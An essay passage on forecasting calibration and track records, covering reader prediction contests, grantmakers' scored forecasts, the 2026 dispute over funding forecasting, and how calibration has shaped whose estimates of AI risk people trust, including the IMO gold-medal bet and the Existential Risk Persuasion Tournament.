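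The reply justifies tracking calibration, but not using it to measure how good a forecaster is. Reading the reasoning behind predictions can also reveal inconsistencies, as Mowshowitz's review of his own predictions for 2021 shows. He had given a 60% chance that a new coronavirus variant would make up more than a quarter of cases, and a 70% chance that the United States would average fewer than 10,000 cases a day that December. He saw in the review that he had taken new variants seriously without working out how they would affect his other predictions. He could have found that inconsistency before either question was settled.

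### Ranking people and machines

A LessWrong user compared Alexander's probabilities for 2021 with those of Mowshowitz and of prediction markets on the same questions, so nobody could gain by choosing easy ones. The markets did best. Mowshowitz came second, ahead of Alexander, but he had seen Alexander's numbers before choosing his own.

Alexander then moved to contests for his readers. In January 2023, about 3,300 people gave probabilities on fifty questions about the coming year, spending no more than five minutes on each. Another 460 entries came from people who could study everyone's answers and do as much research as they liked. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) gives the results, and the table below shows some of them. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Manifold is a play-money prediction market, and Metaculus is a website that combines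 its users' forecasts, giving more weight to users with better records.

| Forecaster | Percentile among entrants |
|---|---|
| Median of 56 superforecasters | 70th |
| Alexander | 88th |
| Top entrants from 2022 who entered again | 88th |
| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants' forecasts | 95th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Five of the fifteen top scorers from the 2022 contest entered again in 2023, and on average they did about as well as Alexander. He concluded that most winners are around the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest to luck. Five people is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to defer to last year's winners. The combined forecasts of many people were more reliable than nearly any individual's. One possible exception was Ezra Karger, an economist who came seventh in 2022 and then beat all but four entrants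 in 2023.

A ranking shows only how forecasters compare with one another. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that getting 85% of questions right means nothing until we know how hard they were. He wrote the essay in mid-2026, when AI systems were close to the best human forecasters. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and an AI had come third. Partway through the summer cup, two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Alexander judged the contest between humans and AI too close to call, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead in everything else. If the trend in Metaculus scores continued, AI would be well ahead within a year.

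Alexander is enthusiastic about such rankings, but he doesn't always defer to forecasters who do well in them. He asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He rejected both forecasts, arguing that the systems had a good record on short-term questions but that this one was too unusual. He admitted that it looked bad to do so the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

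### Forecasts about grants

When Open Philanthropy staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. The staff member usually scores the predictions later, often when the grant comes up for renewal, and can see a personal calibration chart.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The predictions were well calibrated across most of the range, but those made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time.

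That group had only eight predictions, but about three failed, when a calibrated forecaster would expect fewer than one to fail. At the other end of the chart are at least forty predictions that the staff also felt nearly sure about. They gave these events less than a 10% chance, 6% on average, and 12% of them happened. By Alexander's method these would count as 94% predictions that came true 88% of the time, which is overconfident, but much less so than in the group of eight. A reader later pointed out that small errors in the same direction at both ends add up to evidence of general overconfidence. A straight line fitted to the chart supported this. The 95% interval for its slope was 0.77 to 0.996, and perfect calibration would give a slope of 1.

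The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To see why, it helps to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − discrimination + calibration error,

where b is the share of predictions that came true. Here b was 51%, so the first part is almost exactly 0.25. Prieto gives discrimination as 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. That leaves only about 0.004 for calibration error. If the staff had corrected every trace of miscalibration, their score would have improved from 0.217 to 0.213.

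Someone would achieve a discrimination of 0.037 by sorting events into two equal piles, one in which 69% of the events happen and another in which 31% do. Forecasts like these give useful information about a grant, but they could be much better. Luke Muehlhauser attributes the result to a lack of research, which discrimination requires for each question, because staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether more accurate forecasts would justify the extra time.

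Open Philanthropy's staff mostly wrote and scored their own predictions, so they may have picked easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Hundreds of overdue predictions remained unscored, and these may differ from the rest. Surprisingly, forecasts about the distant future were as accurate as those about the next year or two, perhaps because staff attempted long-range predictions only when the answer seemed fairly clear.

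The charity evaluator GiveWell found a similar pattern. Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 with known results. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% came true. Both errors are overconfidence, since the probabilities were too far from 50%.

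GiveWell considered other lessons more important than the score. Its researchers and the organisations they fund were often too optimistic about timelines, including those for their own work. In January 2022 the researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 a water treatment programme would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then they had too little new data to update the analysis, so they couldn't tell whether the forecast was right. Even if the forecaster is well calibrated, a forecast like that can't inform a decision due on the same date.

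### Did keeping score improve decisions?

The two organisations' reviews show that grantmakers can state fairly well-calibrated probabilities, and they show where those probabilities go wrong, but not whether this leads to better grants. Neither review identifies a grant that staff would have decided differently because of the scores, and neither compares decisions made with and without forecasts. In 2026, the question of whether forecasting improves grants became part of a public dispute about forecasting as a whole.

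Marcus Abramovitch, the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting with little result. He wrote that they could point to hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but not to important decisions that forecasts had clearly improved. He thought funders had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. They had paid for platforms and research, and much less often for forecasts on questions that someone needed answered. He believed the money kept coming because forecasting had become part of the community's culture, as a game that feels productive and suits people who enjoy being right when others are wrong.

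Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and co-founded it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details. He did cite a forecasting tournament that helped inspire Coefficient Giving to fund better tests of AI systems. He argued that forecasting research resembles the work of think tanks, whose influence is spread out and hard to measure, and that funders should judge both by the same standard. He conceded that the impact of forecasting had fallen far short of what he once hoped for, and that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

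Confidential successes may well be real, but outsiders can't assess them. Abramovitch's demand for visible results is also harder to meet for forecasting than for a charity that hands out bed nets, since advice can improve a decision without anyone being able to prove it. But the public example shows only that forecasts influenced a decision, and a critic in the discussion rightly objected that influence can be good or bad. The economist Eva Vivalt said in the same discussion that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which may provide better evidence. She already uses forecasts of experimental results to work out how many participants a study needs.

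A superforecaster on the staff of Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs and has itself funded forecasting, thought that further spending on precise calibration was probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. The people this staff member interviewed about a recent grant valued the work that goes into a forecast, such as finding a useful question and bringing disagreements into the open. According to Open Philanthropy's figures, its staff also had almost nothing left to gain from better calibration, and much more to gain from learning about each grant.

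Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It gave no reason in its notice, and said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. A commenter on Abramovitch's post said the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The commenter expected the change to make forecasting grants more useful, because they would now have to meet the same criteria as everything else in those other funds. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected the organisation to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

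## How has calibration affected who is believed about AI risk?

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group linked to effective altruism, published an online calculator for deciding how much to worry about AI. Users picked the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu whose lowest option was 0.01%, and several complained that this was far too high. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". In his Slate Star Codex essay "On Overconfidence", Scott Alexander replied that nobody could justify a probability that low.

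Alexander's evidence came from trivia experiments. People who say they are 99% sure of a true-or-false answer are wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time. To justify a one-in-a-million estimate, he wrote, a person would have to make a million similar predictions about future technology and be wrong only about once. The sceptics also disagreed with leading AI researchers, whose survey answers implied a risk of about 4% by his arithmetic.

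The argument is strong evidence against a risk estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't support any particular larger number. Suppose a sceptic's reasoning has a probability m of being mistaken, and the risk would be r if it were. The overall risk is then at least m × r. If m is 5% and r is 2%, that gives 0.1%, while if m is 20% and r is 50%, it gives 10%. Both are far above one in a million, and the trivia experiments provide no basis for choosing between them.

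Alexander also grants that tiny probabilities are sometimes justified. Anyone who knows how lotteries work can say that a particular ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning. But anyone who gives a probability that small must be equally sure that they have the right model. He mentions investment bankers who gave their trading strategy a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year, shortly before the 2007 financial crisis made it fail. The same reasoning counts against people who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone.

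### Yudkowsky's own predictions

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though that outcome was virtually certain. His essay that April on "dying with dignity" alarmed many readers, although it offered few new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took the reaction as a sign that people were deferring to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

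Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions Yudkowsky had made over his career. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a self-improving AI. The AI systems that have since advanced fastest needed enormous amounts of data and computing power.

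Garfinkel said that his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes were cherry-picked and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and that he hadn't shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. But he still thought Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic overconfidence. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is, since they may have been early because they were overconfident.

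Readers can't measure Yudkowsky's calibration from the list because he gave no probabilities for the failed predictions. He could have been 60% or 99% confident in the nanotechnology forecast.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that anyone who breaks new ground should expect a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. But he thought readers should correct for this and keep giving weight to his ideas, because halving a probability from 90% to 45% rarely changes a decision about a grant. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the real differences are much larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. On that estimate, preventing a catastrophic pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of them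 if the chance of doom is 50%.

Without a tally of Yudkowsky's past answers to show how large Ngo's correction should be, halving his numbers is a guess.

Ngo also recommended that, instead of Garfinkel's post, people read Paul Christiano's list of specific agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, so that they could judge the arguments directly. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. Garfinkel agreed that the list was more useful, but said that non-experts have to defer partly to others and should therefore know those people's track records.

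### Who may claim a track record?

A month before Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Jotto999 (2022) made a more formal complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The post set four conditions for claiming a track record. The forecasts must be recorded in advance, be clear enough for people to agree on what happened, have probabilities attached, and be numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for being slow to move their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier, but he hadn't published forecasts that anyone could compare with theirs.

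Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Jotto999's post. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and a month later it did. He claimed this as a successful prediction. Eli Tyre, another user, pointed out that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third user said that most forecasters would have expected a five-year shift at some point within three years. That user later reported that the date had moved from 2036 to 2043 within about two months, and then back to 2038.

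Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the demand was selective. Hardly anyone in the field meets the four conditions, and Jotto999 had promoted Garfinkel's list of informal predictions, which doesn't meet them either. Christiano defended the demand, saying that Yudkowsky had repeatedly presented himself as a better predictor than other people and had used this to dismiss their arguments.

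Both points are fair. It is reasonable to ask for a track record from someone who cites their foresight as a reason to believe them. But by Jotto999's rules, a person without a scored record hasn't shown either good or bad calibration, and those rules also apply to the people Yudkowsky criticises. A later reviewer of the post argued more broadly that almost none of the confidence in predictions, even among rationalists, is based on calibration data.

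### Forecasters with scores

Some forecasters have scored records, and people have listened to their views on AI because of them. The forecasting team Samotsvety, which beat 98% of entrants in Alexander's 2023 contest, published estimates of AI risk in September 2022. On average, its members gave about a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. One member, Eli Lifland, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass humans. The scenario's website introduces him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

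Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had taken part in the dispute over Jotto999's post. He said that his forecasts about human-level AI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but that he had little record to prove it, and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky.

A leaderboard position can get a scenario read, but it doesn't settle much once critics engage with the content. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, replies to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly. It refers readers to the group's detailed forecasts of AI timelines and argues about how fast doctors, lawyers and programmers are adopting AI. Lifland's record on geopolitical questions would not have helped much in this dispute, which is about how AI works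 and spreads.

### A gold medal as a test

Yudkowsky, Christiano and a large group of scored forecasters all gave probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which has since happened. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best secondary-school students attempt six very hard problems. Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on this question in November 2021 while looking for a concrete disagreement about AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%, which he treated as exactly 16% after emailing Yudkowsky.

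The other forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated threats to humanity and answered shorter-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the superforecasters put the probability of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%.

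In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), its model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. The table gives each forecast's logarithmic score and the score it would have earned if no AI had reached gold.

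| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score in bits, given gold | Score in bits, had there been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | −3.54 | −0.13 |
| Christiano | 8% | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −5.44 | −0.03 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Yudkowsky did best of the four, but all of them thought gold was unlikely, and an uninformed guess of 50% would have beaten them. A commenter on Christiano's post also beat them with a forecast of 30%, which the commenter described as just an intuition.

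One result can't show who is calibrated, since about one in twelve events forecast at 8% should happen. Christiano at first suggested that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. A commenter thought 5% more weight would be more accurate, and Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question. Christiano had also said in advance that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

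The result also depended on which problems the contest happened to set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, which fits that forecast.

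### Were the experts or the superforecasters right?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three of the other answered questions concerned language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
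| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results count in the experts' favour on AI progress. If the results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is six bits of evidence. The evidence is much weaker than that, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would have missed all four.

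The result on AI doesn't extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

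The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the participants who did best on these questions held different views about long-term dangers, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This makes it hard to settle the argument about AI risk by trusting the most accurate forecasters, because those in the tournament had no distinctive view. But only a handful of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who are good at forecasting AI give higher or lower estimates of the danger.

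### Can anyone check a forecast of extinction?

The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these numbers.

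Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a sceptic might accept if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would believe a forecaster about an alien landing because they had predicted elections well.

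They add that ordinary scores barely detect errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never says less than 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet they estimate it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

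Those figures are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of those would need to concern events with a probability below 1%. Such errors are therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a thousand or so rare events resembling an AI catastrophe on which to test a forecaster.

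The best reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, as Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and then at Metaculus, points out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Words like these don't show how large a risk the speaker has in mind, while numbers let other people find the exact point of disagreement and say what would change their minds.

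Her own example shows the benefit, though not quite as she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. Together, the last two estimates imply an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. The sceptic would not have noticed this inconsistency if they had only called the risk "negligible".

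Hickman's reply supports using numbers to reason and argue, which is a weaker claim than saying they are accurate enough to justify a law. She also suggests that people who are consistently surprised by the pace of AI progress deserve less trust when they call it hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more milestones, but not at predicting extinction. A commenter on their essay noted that their doubts also apply to their own position, because if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

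Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting has become a source of authority within the AI safety community partly for social reasons. They draw on *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study by Shazeda Ahmed and other colleagues of theirs at Princeton, which examines how the community builds itself and produces knowledge at the same time. The study identifies four main sites where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps explain why the community relies on practices such as forecasting where other scientists rely on peer review.

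Hardly anyone has measured whether calibration changes whom people believe about AI. The evidence that it does is mostly documents like these and the testimony of people involved, such as Garfinkel's impression that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky. The tournament came closest to measuring the effect, because it brought together specialists and people with strong forecasting records and paid them to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.
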